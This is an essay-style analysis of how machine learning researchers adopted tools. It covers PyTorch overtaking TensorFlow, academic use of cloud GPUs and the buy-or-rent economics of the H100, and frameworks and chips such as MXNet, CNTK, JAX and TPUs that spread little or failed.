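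These effects can explain why PyTorch kept its lead but not how it gained it, because in 2017 they all favoured TensorFlow, which had far more users and published code. The first PyTorch users must have switched because they found it better to work with. It also helped that switching was fairly easy, since both frameworks used Python and researchers often write much of their code afresh for a new project.

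Eager execution alone was not enough to make a framework popular. Chainer, also in Python, offered it from 2015 but stayed far less popular than TensorFlow. Paszke and colleagues attribute Chainer's limits to its speed. In their tests it trained AlexNet at about half the speed of PyTorch but was slightly faster on ResNet-50, so speed is at most part of the explanation. Facebook's support for PyTorch probably mattered too, because researchers could expect someone to still be maintaining the framework in a few years.

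The evidence for all these reasons is weaker than the evidence that the change happened. Horace He was giving his own judgement, and nobody seems to have surveyed the people who switched in 2018 and 2019 to ask why. Paszke and colleagues conceded that it is hard to measure how design decisions affect ease of use. They counted mentions instead, which shows that PyTorch was popular but doesn't explain why researchers chose it.

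### TensorFlow 2 and the forecast

Google tried to remove PyTorch's main advantage by making eager execution the default in TensorFlow 2. It announced this change near the end of 2018 and released the new version in September 2019. Around the same time, PyTorch added TorchScript, which could turn programs into graphs that ran without Python, so the two designs became much more alike.

Converting an eager program into a graph is difficult. One method, tracing, runs the program on an example and records the operations. If the program contains a condition, tracing records only the branch that the example took. The other method analyses the Python code itself, which in effect means reimplementing much of the Python language. Both frameworks offered both methods, but PyTorch users could ignore them until they needed a graph, while TensorFlow users had to learn a new standard way of working.

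Horace He predicted in 2019 that researchers would return to TensorFlow slowly, if at all. He thought that matching PyTorch's features wouldn't be enough once most researchers used PyTorch, because their collaborators and shared code would be there too. The release of TensorFlow 2 was a good test of this prediction. If researchers had been switching only for eager execution, many should have stopped switching, or switched back, when TensorFlow offered it too.

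Researchers did not return to TensorFlow after TensorFlow 2 came out. KDnuggets' *OpenAI is Adopting PyTorch… They Aren't Alone* (2020) reported 166 papers using PyTorch and 74 using TensorFlow at NeurIPS 2019, a leading conference where TensorFlow had been ahead the year before. Most of those researchers had probably finished their experiments before the new version's release, so these figures show only that the trend toward PyTorch was still strong at the time. O'Connor used later data from Papers with Code. In his most recent quarter, which seems to be late 2022, researchers created 3,319 repositories. Nearly 70% used PyTorch and 4% used TensorFlow, down from 11% a year earlier. He found that TensorFlow's share declined almost continuously before and after the new version.

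The prediction was therefore correct for at least three years, but it's less clear whether the reason behind it was right. Shared code and collaborators would explain the evidence well. But Horace He had the impression from user complaints that eager execution in TensorFlow 2 was slow and used too much memory. If so, TensorFlow hadn't really caught up, and some researchers may have stayed away because they still found it worse.

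The upgrade to TensorFlow 2 may even have driven researchers away. They had to change their TensorFlow 1 programs to take full advantage of it, and anyone already rewriting code could move it to PyTorch with not much more effort. O'Connor adds that the incompatibility made older TensorFlow research harder to build on. As a result, the large stock of published TensorFlow code became less of a reason to stay.

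El aoun, Tidjon and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Library Usage and Dependency in Deep Learning Frameworks*, counted yearly calls to each framework's functions in 1,484 active GitHub projects with more than 50 stars and more than three contributors. Calls to TensorFlow began to fall in 2019, while calls to PyTorch rose. The researchers conclude that people found TensorFlow 2 hard to adapt to and started to leave.

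PyTorch had already overtaken TensorFlow at the research conferences by the middle of 2019, and the finished version of TensorFlow 2 didn't come out until September. The upgrade may have put researchers off TensorFlow and sped up the move, but it can't have started it. Researchers who moved didn't always abandon TensorFlow. Among projects that combined several libraries, 22% contained traces of both TensorFlow and PyTorch.

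Some organisations made a collective decision to change frameworks instead of leaving the choice to each researcher. OpenAI made PyTorch its standard framework in 2020. DeepMind, Google's London research laboratory, had settled on TensorFlow in 2016 but announced in 2020 that it was using JAX, a newer Google framework, to speed up its research. Google's own researchers were therefore leaving TensorFlow too, but for JAX rather than PyTorch.

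### Companies changed later

Outside research, TensorFlow kept its lead for much longer. Rosenzvaig (2019), in *The battle*, presented a survey of 3,000 developers in January 2019, when PyTorch had probably just passed TensorFlow at the research conferences. According to the reprint, DZone's *the battle tensorflow vs pytorch*, TensorFlow had 3.4 times as many users as PyTorch. More than half of the PyTorch users also used TensorFlow, but only 15% of the TensorFlow users also used PyTorch. (The article also gives shares of 86% for TensorFlow and 11% for PyTorch, which fit that ratio only if the 11% used PyTorch alone.)

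The gap was much smaller in a different survey from 2019, of more than 1,300 people. Gradient Flow reports that about half of the respondents used TensorFlow and a third used PyTorch. That survey was about AI in large companies, so its respondents may have known the newer tools better. TensorFlow was ahead in both surveys, whereas Horace He found PyTorch ahead at the conferences.

Job advertisements show companies beginning to move to PyTorch. According to KDnuggets, TensorFlow appeared in three times as many listings as PyTorch in early 2019, but only twice as many ten months later. Horace He had counted almost equal numbers of new listings, 1,541 for TensorFlow and 1,437 for PyTorch. These figures are compatible, because TensorFlow's three-to-one lead would shrink if both frameworks gained about the same number of listings.

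Companies had practical reasons to wait. Researchers typically worked with datasets that fitted on one machine and used fewer than eight GPUs. They cared about how fast they could try a new idea, and a 10% speedup in a program made no difference to them. But the same speedup can save a lot of money for a company that runs a network millions of times a day. The company may also need to run the network on phones or on servers that don't run Python, and to update it without interrupting the service. Google had designed TensorFlow to meet all these needs.

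PyTorch added these features slowly. Its first support for phones was still experimental in 2019, its system for running networks on servers followed in 2020, and another tool for phone apps came in late 2022. O'Connor still judged TensorFlow better for deployment then. Many companies were in a similar position to the southern farmers in Griliches's study, who couldn't plant hybrid corn until breeders had made a variety for their region. Researchers had a version of PyTorch that suited them in 2017, but many companies didn't have one until at least 2020. Measuring both groups' adoption from January 2017 therefore makes the companies look slower to accept PyTorch than they were.

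Facebook moved to PyTorch quickly. Facebook AI's *PyTorch builds the future of AI and machine learning at Facebook* reports that a little over a year into the migration, 93% of the company's new models for identifying and analysing content were in PyTorch, and more than 1,700 PyTorch models were in production. But few other companies could do the same, because Facebook had developed PyTorch, employed the people who could add whatever was missing, and could tell its engineers to switch.

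### Kaggle's crossover in 2023

Kaggle's users include students, hobbyists and working data analysts, and its public notebooks show which libraries they load. In *Kaggle Chronicles*, Bönisch and Losaria (2025) extracted the import statements from about 5.4 million of these notebooks. PyTorch began to overtake TensorFlow there only in late 2023, about five years later than at the research conferences.

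Bönisch and Losaria wrote their study for a Kaggle contest and note that it has not been peer-reviewed. But import statements are better evidence of use than mentions in a paper, and the number of notebooks is very large. The main doubt is whom the notebooks represent, because many Kaggle users are learners who copy notebooks and tutorials written years earlier. An old framework can therefore stay common there long after experts have stopped using it. Google has also owned Kaggle since 2017 and runs courses and events there, which may have kept TensorFlow, its own framework, visible to users.

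The length of the lag therefore depends mainly on the group. Both groups could install PyTorch for free as soon as it was released, but it took about two years to pass TensorFlow among researchers at the leading conferences and almost seven among Kaggle's users.

### The last stage

PyTorch's share of all research code has hardly grown since about 2022. PyTorch (2024) claimed that over 70% of AI research implementations used the framework, citing an annual report by the Linux Foundation, which manages the project. It also cited a Linux Foundation report that put PyTorch's adoption rate for training models at 63%. Both figures are promotional, but the first is close to the "nearly 70%" that O'Connor found about two years earlier.

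In O'Connor's Papers with Code figures, PyTorch was used in about 70% of all repositories and about 95% of those that used either PyTorch or TensorFlow (70 of every 74). PyTorch had almost completely replaced TensorFlow, but about a quarter of repositories used neither framework. Whether this counts as use by nearly all researchers therefore depends on which repositories are included. If 70% is near the maximum share for PyTorch, a calculation that assumes it will reach 100% makes the last part of the change look slower than it was.

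By this time, people who stayed with TensorFlow were losing access to other people's work. Hugging Face, a company that hosts trained models for others to download, received over 45,000 new PyTorch-only models in 2022 and about 4,000 that worked only with TensorFlow. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) announced on 1 December that the company's main software library would stop supporting TensorFlow and Flax, a neural network library based on JAX. The company's library contains code for more than 400 model designs, and people install it over three million times a day. It now runs only on PyTorch, although Hugging Face is working with JAX developers to keep its models compatible with their tools.

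A researcher who wants to use a newly published language model in TensorFlow may now have to translate the model herself. The shared code that Horace He described made PyTorch more convenient in 2019, and by the end of 2025 a lack of such code had made TensorFlow impractical for much research. That was almost nine years after PyTorch's release and about seven years after it passed TensorFlow at the conferences, so researchers took far longer to drop the old tool than to adopt the new one.

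TensorFlow remains useful outside research. *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) favours PyTorch for research but finds that TensorFlow has the fuller set of tools for running finished products, much as Horace He concluded six years earlier. There seems to be no independent count of research papers for 2026. Papers with Code, the obvious source, closed in July 2025, and the Kaggle data end the month before, with PyTorch still ahead.

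## Cloud compute in machine learning research

PyTorch almost completely replaced TensorFlow in research, but rented computers have never replaced the ones that universities own. Amazon began renting out computers by the hour in 2006 and added GPUs in 2010, but in 2024 most academics in a small survey had no budget for cloud compute. Many researchers rent occasionally, usually because they need a lot of GPUs for a short time or want to start without setting anything up. Owning a GPU is often cheaper than renting one if a group keeps it reasonably busy, though the way universities pay for things can make owning look cheaper than it is.

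### Renting by the hour

A cloud provider rents out computers in large data centers over the internet. The customer picks a type of machine, gets control of it within minutes, runs her program and shuts the machine down. She pays for the hours the machine runs, while the provider buys the hardware, repairs it and pays for the electricity. A laboratory that buys its own machine pays most of the cost up front, so an idle machine costs it almost as much as a busy one.

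Amazon opened EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud), its service for renting computers, to a limited number of testers in August 2006. A machine about as powerful as a 1.7 GHz Xeon cost 10 cents an hour, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Beta*. One early user planned to use EC2 to analyse brain scans, which took 15 to 20 machines for a couple of hours every few weeks. Renting twenty machines for two hours cost $4, so buying them for such occasional work would have made little sense.

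Amazon added GPUs to its cloud on 15 November 2010, offering machines with two Nvidia Tesla M2050 cards each (Amazon, 2010). *Amazon Launches Supercomputing In The Cloud* (Babcock, 2010) gave the price as $2.10 an hour. Amazon expected customers from oil and gas exploration, graphics rendering and engineering design, and did not mention machine learning. Anyone could now rent two GPUs, almost two years before AlexNet. A run as long as AlexNet's five to six days would have cost $250 to $300. One run was affordable, but a group that needed dozens would soon have spent more than the price of two gaming cards like AlexNet's.

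Amazon's next new machine for GPU computing, with up to eight Tesla K80 cards, came in the autumn of 2016, according to TOP500 (2016). This time Amazon listed artificial intelligence among the likely uses. Google began renting out K80s in February 2017, after Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Google Rolls Out GPU Cloud Service* (Feldman, 2017). While ImageNet teams were moving to GPUs, Amazon's main machine for GPU computing was one it had introduced in 2010, so part of the delay in renting was probably due to a lag in availability.

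Google also offered free use of GPUs through Colab, a service that lets people write Python in a web page and run it on Google's computers. GPU support began around 22 January 2018, according to a Yamaguchi University blog post from 24 January, *ColaboratoryでGPU計算* (2018). Users could run a K80 for up to 12 hours at a time, according to KDnuggets' *Fast.ai Lesson 1 on Google Colab (Free GPU)* (2018). Google later upgraded the free cards to the newer T4, according to NVIDIA's *Run RAPIDS on Google Colab*. In February 2020, Google added a paid version with faster GPUs for $9.99 a month. Colab suited exercises and small experiments better than long ones, since a run as long as AlexNet's would have needed at least ten free sessions.

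Since 2023, AWS customers have been able to reserve the newest GPUs for a future date, and only for as long as they need them (*Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2*, 2026). Amazon probably introduced these reservations because customers could not always get the GPUs on demand.

### Who rents

Nobody seems to have measured the share of machine learning researchers who rent compute year by year, so we can't fit an adoption curve or estimate a takeover time. The available surveys asked different questions of different people.

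The largest survey that distinguishes owned machines from others is reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It covered US researchers in the spring and summer of 2022 and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Among academics, 82% used on-premise compute, meaning machines that their own institution runs, and 46% used nothing else. Among industry researchers, 52% used on-premise compute and 22% used nothing else. The other 54% of academics and 78% of industry researchers got at least some of their compute elsewhere, presumably mostly by renting it. These shares count a researcher who rented one GPU for an afternoon the same as one who rented everything.

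*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024, and 85% reported a monthly cloud budget of $0. The typical respondent could use four of their institution's GPUs for days at a time. The researchers recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups, and about 60% were PhD students. Even if the sample had been random, the true share with no cloud budget could be anywhere from about 73% to 92%.

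In 2022, 54% of academics used compute from elsewhere, but two years later only 15% had a budget for it. Both can be true, because a student without a budget can use Colab for free or run experiments on an account that her supervisor pays for. Most likely, many academics rented a little and few relied on renting. If any use counts, renting may have reached half of US academics within twelve years of Amazon first offering GPUs, but the share with a budget was still far from half after thirteen.

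There is little newer evidence, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still cites the 85% figure. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 first authors and analysed papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other work builds on. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 312 natural language processing researchers. Of those who said how many GPUs they had available, 62% had fewer than eight, but their answers don't show who owned the GPUs.

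Counting papers worked for measuring PyTorch adoption, but it works badly for cloud compute. Only 16.5% of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined stated how many GPUs had been used. Where the researchers could compare a paper with its author's own account, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that about half of the papers at two leading language conferences named the GPU model, but the model name doesn't show whether the GPU was in a university or a cloud provider's data centre.

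NeurIPS asks authors to state whether they used an internal cluster or a cloud provider, so a researcher could use the answers to track cloud use over time. They would first have to decide how to count papers that used a mix of hardware, such as *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026). Its experiments took about 150 hours on GPUs from Kaggle and the cloud company Modal and about 100 hours on an Apple computer, plus further runs on H100s.

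All of these measures also miss people who send requests to a commercial language model. They use the provider's GPUs, but they pay by the amount of text instead of by the hour and may not think of it as cloud compute. This indirect renting could be substantial, since nearly half of the foundation model papers that Hao and colleagues classified were about running trained models, and OpenAI's GPT models were among the most used.

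### Buying or renting an H100

The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Khandelwal and colleagues found a price of $30,000 for one in September 2024, plus about $10,700 for a server that holds eight. A full server therefore cost about $250,700, or $31,300 per GPU. *AquiLLM* (2026) gives September 2026 rental prices of about $2 to $3.50 per hour at specialist providers and $7 to $11 at large ones such as Amazon and Microsoft.

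Owning and renting cost the same when

$$\text{share of time in use} = \frac{\text{cost of owning}}{\text{rental price per hour}\times\text{hours in the GPU's working life}}.$$

Khandelwal and colleagues assume a working life of five years, or 43,800 hours. At $3.50 an hour, $31,300 rents the GPU for about 8,940 of those hours, so a laboratory that expects to use it more than 20% of the time should buy it.

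That is too favourable to buying, because an owner also pays for maintenance, administrators' salaries, power and space, all of which *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025) includes. These costs vary a lot between universities. The table uses an illustrative figure of 10% of the purchase price per year, and also shows the result if the GPU is worth using for only three years.

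| Rental price per hour | Break-even use, purchase price only, 5 years | With running costs, 5 years | With running costs, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 36% | 54% | 77% |
| $3.50 | 20% | 31% | 44% |
| $7 | 10% | 15% | 22% |
| $11 | 6.5% | 10% | 14% |

*Beyond Desktop Computation* (2021) reports that its GPU cluster was actually in use 32% of the time. At that rate, the purchased machines became cheaper than Microsoft's cloud in month 11. For a laboratory with the same rate of use and an H100 that lasts five years, buying would be much cheaper than renting from a large provider. Buying and renting would cost about the same at a rental price of $3.50 an hour, and renting would be cheaper at $2.

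So the answer depends heavily on which provider the laboratory would otherwise use. It also depends on future rental prices. The purchase price here is two years older than the rental prices, and nobody who bought in 2024 could be sure what renting would cost in 2026.

Long reservations are a worse deal for academics than they appear in the table. Khandelwal and colleagues put the cost of a machine with eight A100s, the GPU generation before the H100, at under $200,000 to own and about $650,000 to reserve on Amazon for five years. If the first figure covers only the hardware, running costs would have to reach about $90,000 a year for owning to cost as much as reserving. A reservation also costs the same whether or not anyone uses the machine, so the renter loses the main advantage of renting.

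Renting GPUs is much cheaper than buying them when demand comes in bursts. In 2022, physicists at the ATLAS particle experiment set up a shared pool of rented GPUs that grew from about 15 in August to 200 in October. *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (2023) gives a list price of $3,400 for the three months, compared with about $100,000 to buy 200 GPUs. At that rate, the rent would have taken more than seven years to add up to the purchase price, and the physicists didn't have enough users to keep that many GPUs busy.

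### Why universities kept their own machines

*Cloud and on-premises data center usage* (Chalker, Hillegas and colleagues, 2020) found that most of the university computing centres surveyed were experimenting with the cloud. *Results from a second longitudinal survey of academic research computing* (Broude Geva, Chalker and colleagues, 2021) reported that these centres still relied largely on their own machines and had adopted commercial clouds more slowly than private companies had.

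Researchers often already have access to a cluster, and may pay little or nothing to use it. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) reports that 63 of 102 institutions in the country run at least one. In a 2024 survey, CI Compass (2025), a centre funded by the US National Science Foundation, found that many in-house data centres charge too little for computing, often because they have no proper model of their costs. Researchers then compare a subsidised campus price with the full cloud price and sensibly choose the campus, even where the cloud would cost the university less overall.

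Grant rules can also favor buying. On US federal grants, universities add a percentage for overhead to most spending, but major equipment is exempt. With an overhead rate of 50%, $30,000 of cloud rental costs the grant $45,000 unless the university waives the charge, while $30,000 of equipment costs it $30,000. In the calculation above, overhead would raise the rental price from $3.50 to $5.25 and lower the break-even use from 31% to about 20%. A purchased GPU also keeps working after the grant money for renting runs out.

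Cloud bills are also hard to predict. If someone forgets to shut down a machine with eight H100s at $11 each per hour, a 60-hour weekend costs $5,280. A forgotten job on a campus cluster makes other people wait longer in the queue but doesn't produce an invoice. In Stanford University's *Cloud Agility Personas* (2019), one researcher complained that billing wasn't transparent enough, but another liked being able to check the charges by phone. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025), which concerns teaching, also names cost and unpredictability as the significant drawback of the cloud.

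Moving work to the cloud takes effort and sometimes money. Providers charge for storing data and often for moving it out. Respondents to the CI Compass survey named these charges, along with the cost of compute, as their greatest difficulty, and many organisations responded by combining the cloud with their own machines. People surveyed also mentioned a lack of skills and the work of redesigning their systems. Amazon alone now offers over 1,200 types of machine, so choosing one takes some knowledge.

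Many researchers may not have needed more compute. Gelles and colleagues asked researchers what they would do first if their project's budget doubled. About half said they would hire someone, and only about a fifth said they would buy more or better compute. In the same survey, 43% said they had not rejected a project for lack of compute in the previous two years. But the survey took place in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and demand has probably grown since. Two thirds of the academics in the 2024 survey rated their access to GPUs at three out of five or lower.

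### What drew researchers to the cloud

Respondents to a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues described waiting up to two or three days for GPUs on campus clusters, and "a lot longer during deadlines". A paper deadline is a good reason to rent cloud GPUs, because results that arrive a week late may be useless and the extra GPUs are needed only briefly. Another reason is to train larger models, which 41% of respondents could not do on their cluster because they had no way to run one job across several machines.

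Yet short-term demand may not be the main attraction. Harvard University published a survey that asked 38 institutions what drove their researchers to the cloud, with several answers allowed:

| Reason | Institutions (of 38) |
|---|---|
| Innovation or experimentation | 28 |
| Services the campus lacks, such as GPU machines | 27 |
| Credits from a provider, or terms of a grant | 25 |
| Memory or compute needs too large for the campus | 15 |
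| Extra capacity when campus machines are full | 11 |

The survey covers research computing in general, and its respondents ran or advised on computing, so their view of researchers' motives is second-hand. Still, the results fit *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities*, which reports that US institutions typically invest in the cloud for reasons other than saving money.

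Convenience matters most for people who have no cluster or don't know how to use one. Colab users didn't have to install CUDA, a framework or anything else, and could share their work through Google Drive (9to5Google, *Google introduces Colab Pro w/ faster GPUs, more memory, and longer runtimes*, 2020). A student could start training a small network within minutes of hearing about Colab. Colab removed most of the new costs and procedures that often come with switching from owned to rented machines.

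### Credits, trials and public programmes

Cloud providers have long offered researchers free access. For the 2015 ImageNet contest, Nvidia and IBM offered qualifying teams free cloud servers with two K80 cards each, or four GPUs with 12 GB of memory apiece, according to Nvidia. Teams had about three months between the release of the data and the final deadline. Nearly all of them already used GPUs by then, but using them in the cloud was new. IBM also rented out K80s by the month, so teams could keep using the servers as paying customers. Neither company seems to have published how many teams accepted the offer or how many became customers.

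Universities now hand out cloud credits too. *After the Award* (2026) lists a programme at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that gives researchers credits for Google's cloud. Credits let researchers try renting without spending their own grants, but once the credits expire or run out, they have to pay the ordinary price. This may partly explain why 25 of the 38 institutions named credits or grant terms as a reason for using the cloud, while so few academics had a cloud budget.

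Governments have tried to fill the gap with public compute. In the United States, proposals for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) called for $2.25 billion, and the National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was only about three months old when Khandelwal and colleagues ran their survey, so their results can't show its effect. Gelles and colleagues had earlier found that researchers generally supported the idea, especially grant funding, though some worried that the government would implement it badly. In 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* still treats it as an open question whether such programmes will reach researchers at poorer institutions, and whether those researchers will know how to use them.

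Researchers can also get remote compute through public programmes instead of commercial clouds. A Swiss respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues about a plan to give the country's universities shared access to 10,000 H100s. *AquiLLM* describes research software that was tested without cloud charges on an allocation from ACCESS, a US programme that grants time on academic computers. In both cases researchers use remote machines, as they would in the cloud, but are not billed by the hour. If programmes like these grow, academics could stop running their own machines without becoming customers of Amazon or Google. A survey that offered only "cloud" and "on-premise" as answers would probably misclassify them.

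## Why some tools spread fast and others slowly or not at all

Researchers adopted GPUs and PyTorch within a few years of having a good reason to, took decades to adopt automatic differentiation, and never fully moved to the cloud. The table compares the dates, with empty cells where nobody seems to have measured them.

| Tool | Technique known | Usable tool | Public demonstration | Half the community | Near-complete use |
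|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2004 | 2007 | 2012 | 2012–13 (ImageNet teams) | 2014 (ImageNet teams) |
| CUDA | 2004 | 2007 | 2012 | | |
| Automatic differentiation | 1970 | about 2010 | none | | |
| PyTorch | 2015 | 2017 | none | about the end of 2018 (conference papers) | 2022 (code repositories) |
| Cloud compute | 2006 | 2010 | none | by 2022 (US academics, any use) | not reached |

Some dates in the table depend on what counts as the technique or the usable tool. For CUDA, the technique is programming a graphics chip without graphics commands, which Brook made possible in 2004. For PyTorch, it is eager execution in a neural network framework, which Chainer offered in 2015. Engineers had software for automatic differentiation from 1980, but the table gives the approximate date of Theano because the earlier programs didn't suit most people who trained neural networks. For cloud compute,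 the usable tool is Amazon's first machine with GPUs. PyTorch's last two dates are based on comparisons with TensorFlow alone.

Nobody counted CUDA users separately, but their number must have risen with GPU use because the popular GPU libraries ran on CUDA. GPUs and CUDA are therefore almost the same case, which leaves four cases instead of five.

### Whether a public result sets the pace

The dates suggest that a technique can take a decade or more to go from its first working example to wide use, but that most researchers switch within one to five years once they have seen a decisive result and can get usable software. GPUs fit this pattern best. Half of the ImageNet teams were using them less than a year after AlexNet, about nine years after the first GPU experiments.

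A usable tool comes after the first working technique, so lags measured from the tool have to be shorter. A better test is whether they are also more alike. Measured from the first working technique, the time to reach half the community was three or four years for PyTorch, nine for GPUs, at most 16 for the cloud, and probably more than 45 for automatic differentiation. Measured from the first usable tool, it was two years for PyTorch, six for GPUs, at most 12 for the cloud, and perhaps seven for automatic differentiation, if most researchers had automatic gradients by early 2017. The range shrinks from over 40 years to about ten, so the release of a usable tool does seem to be a better starting date, although most of the improvement comes from automatic differentiation.

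The evidence that a public result speeds adoption is much weaker, because only GPUs and CUDA had one. PyTorch spread nearly as fast without a contest win or record. Cloud compute also lacked a decisive result and spread slowly, which fits the pattern, but its slow spread has other explanations.

We call AlexNet's result "decisive" partly because so many researchers changed their methods afterwards. IDSIA's win in the 2011 traffic sign contest also looked impressive, but most of the field carried on as before. Someone in 2011 trying to predict how quickly GPUs would spread would not have known which result to measure the time from.

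### Frameworks that failed

Many researchers ended up using each of the five tools, so their adoption lags are too optimistic as forecasts for a new tool, which may never spread. Several of PyTorch's competitors failed to spread, even though they had capable developers and, in most cases, the backing of a very large company.

Chainer had the same eager execution as PyTorch a year and a half earlier. Preferred Networks (2019), the Tokyo company that released Chainer in June 2015, announced on 5 December 2019 that it would gradually move its own research to PyTorch and only maintain Chainer from then on. The company thought that frameworks had matured, so having its own no longer gave it a competitive edge, and that PyTorch would make it easier to build on the latest published research. It also pointed out that the mainstream frameworks had by then adopted Chainer's eager execution. Chainer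 itself did not succeed, but if we measure the spread of eager execution instead, the same history is a success that took about three and a half years.

Microsoft released the production version of its framework CNTK 2.0 on 1 June 2017. Less than two years later, on 29 March 2019, it announced that version 2.7 would be the last main release and that it planned no new features after that (Microsoft, 2019). Microsoft credited CNTK with historic breakthroughs in speech recognition, so the framework had already been useful in real research. The CNTK team advised users to rely on ONNX, a common file format for moving trained networks between frameworks, which PyTorch could already export.

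MXNet lasted longer. Researchers at several universities developed it, and its code repository dates from April 2015, according to Ecosyste.ms' *mxnet*. Amazon chose it as its preferred framework in November 2016, after what an Amazon blog post, All Things Distributed's *MXNet* (2016), describes as a thorough evaluation. Amazon promised to contribute code, documentation and tools for moving programs from other frameworks. MXNet let users choose between the two designs that distinguished PyTorch from TensorFlow, and write in Python, R, Julia and several other languages.

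The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects, accepted MXNet into its incubator in January 2017 and made it a full project in September 2022. Development mostly stopped within months. In June 2023, the maintainer szha (2023), in *[RFC] Future of Apache MXNet* wrote that the project had attracted 875 contributors, but that its position was no longer enough to sustain it, given what other frameworks offered. He asked whether to find new maintainers, change direction or retire. The foundation's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2023) record a unanimous vote that September to end the project because of inactivity. Companies then withdrew their support. Nvidia's DALI library, for example, dropped MXNet after version 1.39 (NVIDIA, *MXNet*).

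Google had a more ambitious failure with Swift for TensorFlow, which built automatic differentiation into Swift, Apple's programming language for phones and computers. *Swift for TensorFlow Now Open Source on GitHub* (Waters, 2018) reported its release as an open-source project on 1 May 2018, and Google archived it in February 2021. The team later described it as "an experiment in the next-generation platform for machine learning", and if that is all it was, calling it a failed product is a little unfair. The team could also list some lasting results, including work on differentiation that continues in Swift's official compiler. But few machine learning researchers seem to have switched to Swift because of it.

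### JAX and TPUs

Some tools spread widely in a few organisations and hardly at all elsewhere. JAX came from the people who had built the original Autograd. It can compute derivatives in forward as well as reverse mode, which makes second derivatives much faster. It can also automatically apply a function to many examples at once or run it across several chips. Horace He wrote in The Gradient in 2019 that he expected JAX to attract a small, devoted following, as Autograd had. Eleven ICML papers had used Autograd even though it couldn't run on a GPU.

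That forecast underestimated JAX in one respect, because some of the best-funded laboratories in the field use it. DeepMind was already using it by 2020, and Iyer and Kilaru (2025), in *Building production AI on Google Cloud TPUs with JAX*, name Anthropic, xAI and Apple as companies that use it to build large models. Iyer and Kilaru work at Google, which has an interest in advertising famous users, and they call JAX "one of the tools" at these companies, which doesn't show how heavily the companies rely on it.

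JAX probably accounts for a small share of published papers, but nobody seems to have measured it. O'Connor's figures for late 2022 give a rough upper limit. About a quarter of research repositories used neither PyTorch nor TensorFlow, including those that used other frameworks or none at all. Three years later, Hugging Face dropped its JAX-based versions of models, which it would be unlikely to do if a large share of its users depended on them. A large laboratory can manage without such shared code because it can write most of its own, but a student usually can't.

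TPUs (tensor processing units), the chips that Google designs for machine learning, are in a similar position. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. But TPUs are rare in openly published research. Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024* counts 44,389 papers that used Nvidia chips that year and 1,702 that used TPUs, a ratio of 26 to 1. The TPU figure had grown almost elevenfold in a year, but Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects a 7% fall for 2026, with Nvidia still at about 91% of all chip mentions.

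A few large buyers outside Google do want TPUs. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) lists Anthropic contracts for 5 gigawatts of TPUs, compared with about 1.3 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity. Many of the index's figures are upper limits, and not all of the contracted chips are running yet. Their use may not show up in papers either. Air Street Press warns that its counts miss most of what closed laboratories do.

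In a talk for PyTorch Conference Europe (2026), Google's engineers acknowledged that TPUs had historically been tied to TensorFlow and JAX, which most researchers don't use. This was one obstacle to using TPUs outside Google. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, April 2026) presented software to run PyTorch directly on the chips. In the accompanying slides, van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026), from Meta and Google, call PyTorch the number one framework. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* (2026) reports that TorchTPU was still in private testing in early September, with an open-source release expected around the middle of October. If the framework was the main obstacle, TPUs should become noticeably more common in papers over the following two or three years.

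Start-ups have had even less success with new chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4 (June 2025)* (2025) reports that six start-ups together appeared in 586 papers in 2024, and that nearly all papers on such chips have an author from the company that makes them. By that measure, outside researchers have hardly adopted these chips.

### Choosing a framework at random in 2016

When Amazon chose MXNet in November 2016, its blog post named six popular frameworks: Caffe, CNTK, MXNet, TensorFlow, Theano and Torch. By 2019, in Horace He's judgement, only PyTorch and TensorFlow were still serious contenders, so five of the six had dropped out of contention within three years. Most authors at the leading conferences were not using the sixth, TensorFlow, by then. A researcher choosing a framework when Amazon did could not have picked PyTorch, because it came out two months later.

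A researcher who chose a framework at random would have had to learn another one later or work in a shrinking minority, whichever she chose. Real researchers did somewhat better because they didn't choose at random and TensorFlow was already the most popular. But even TensorFlow, the safest choice, was the majority tool for only about two years.

Adding Chainer, PyTorch, JAX and Swift for TensorFlow to Amazon's six makes ten frameworks. Only TensorFlow and PyTorch are known to have reached half of research papers, in counts that compare just those two. Caffe or Theano may have done so in earlier years that nobody counted. Even if both did, most of the ten never reached half, so the median time from release to half the community is infinite. PyTorch's two years is a reasonable estimate for a framework that is going to win, but in 2016 nobody could tell which one would.

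### Comparing the causes

We can use the tools that failed to test explanations that look convincing when applied only to successes. An advantage isn't enough by itself if a tool had it and still failed, and it isn't necessary if another tool spread quickly without it.

The most obvious explanation is the size of the gain, and the adoption of GPUs fits it. Few researchers used shaders for their small speed-ups, but nearly every ImageNet team switched to GPUs after AlexNet's large win. MXNet is a counterexample, because it offered large gains but did not spread widely. In Amazon's tests, it trained an image network faster than any other library. Its scaling efficiency was 85%, so eight GPUs would do the work of almost seven. One user replied to szha's post that MXNet could run large models that didn't fit on his GPU with PyTorch or TensorFlow.

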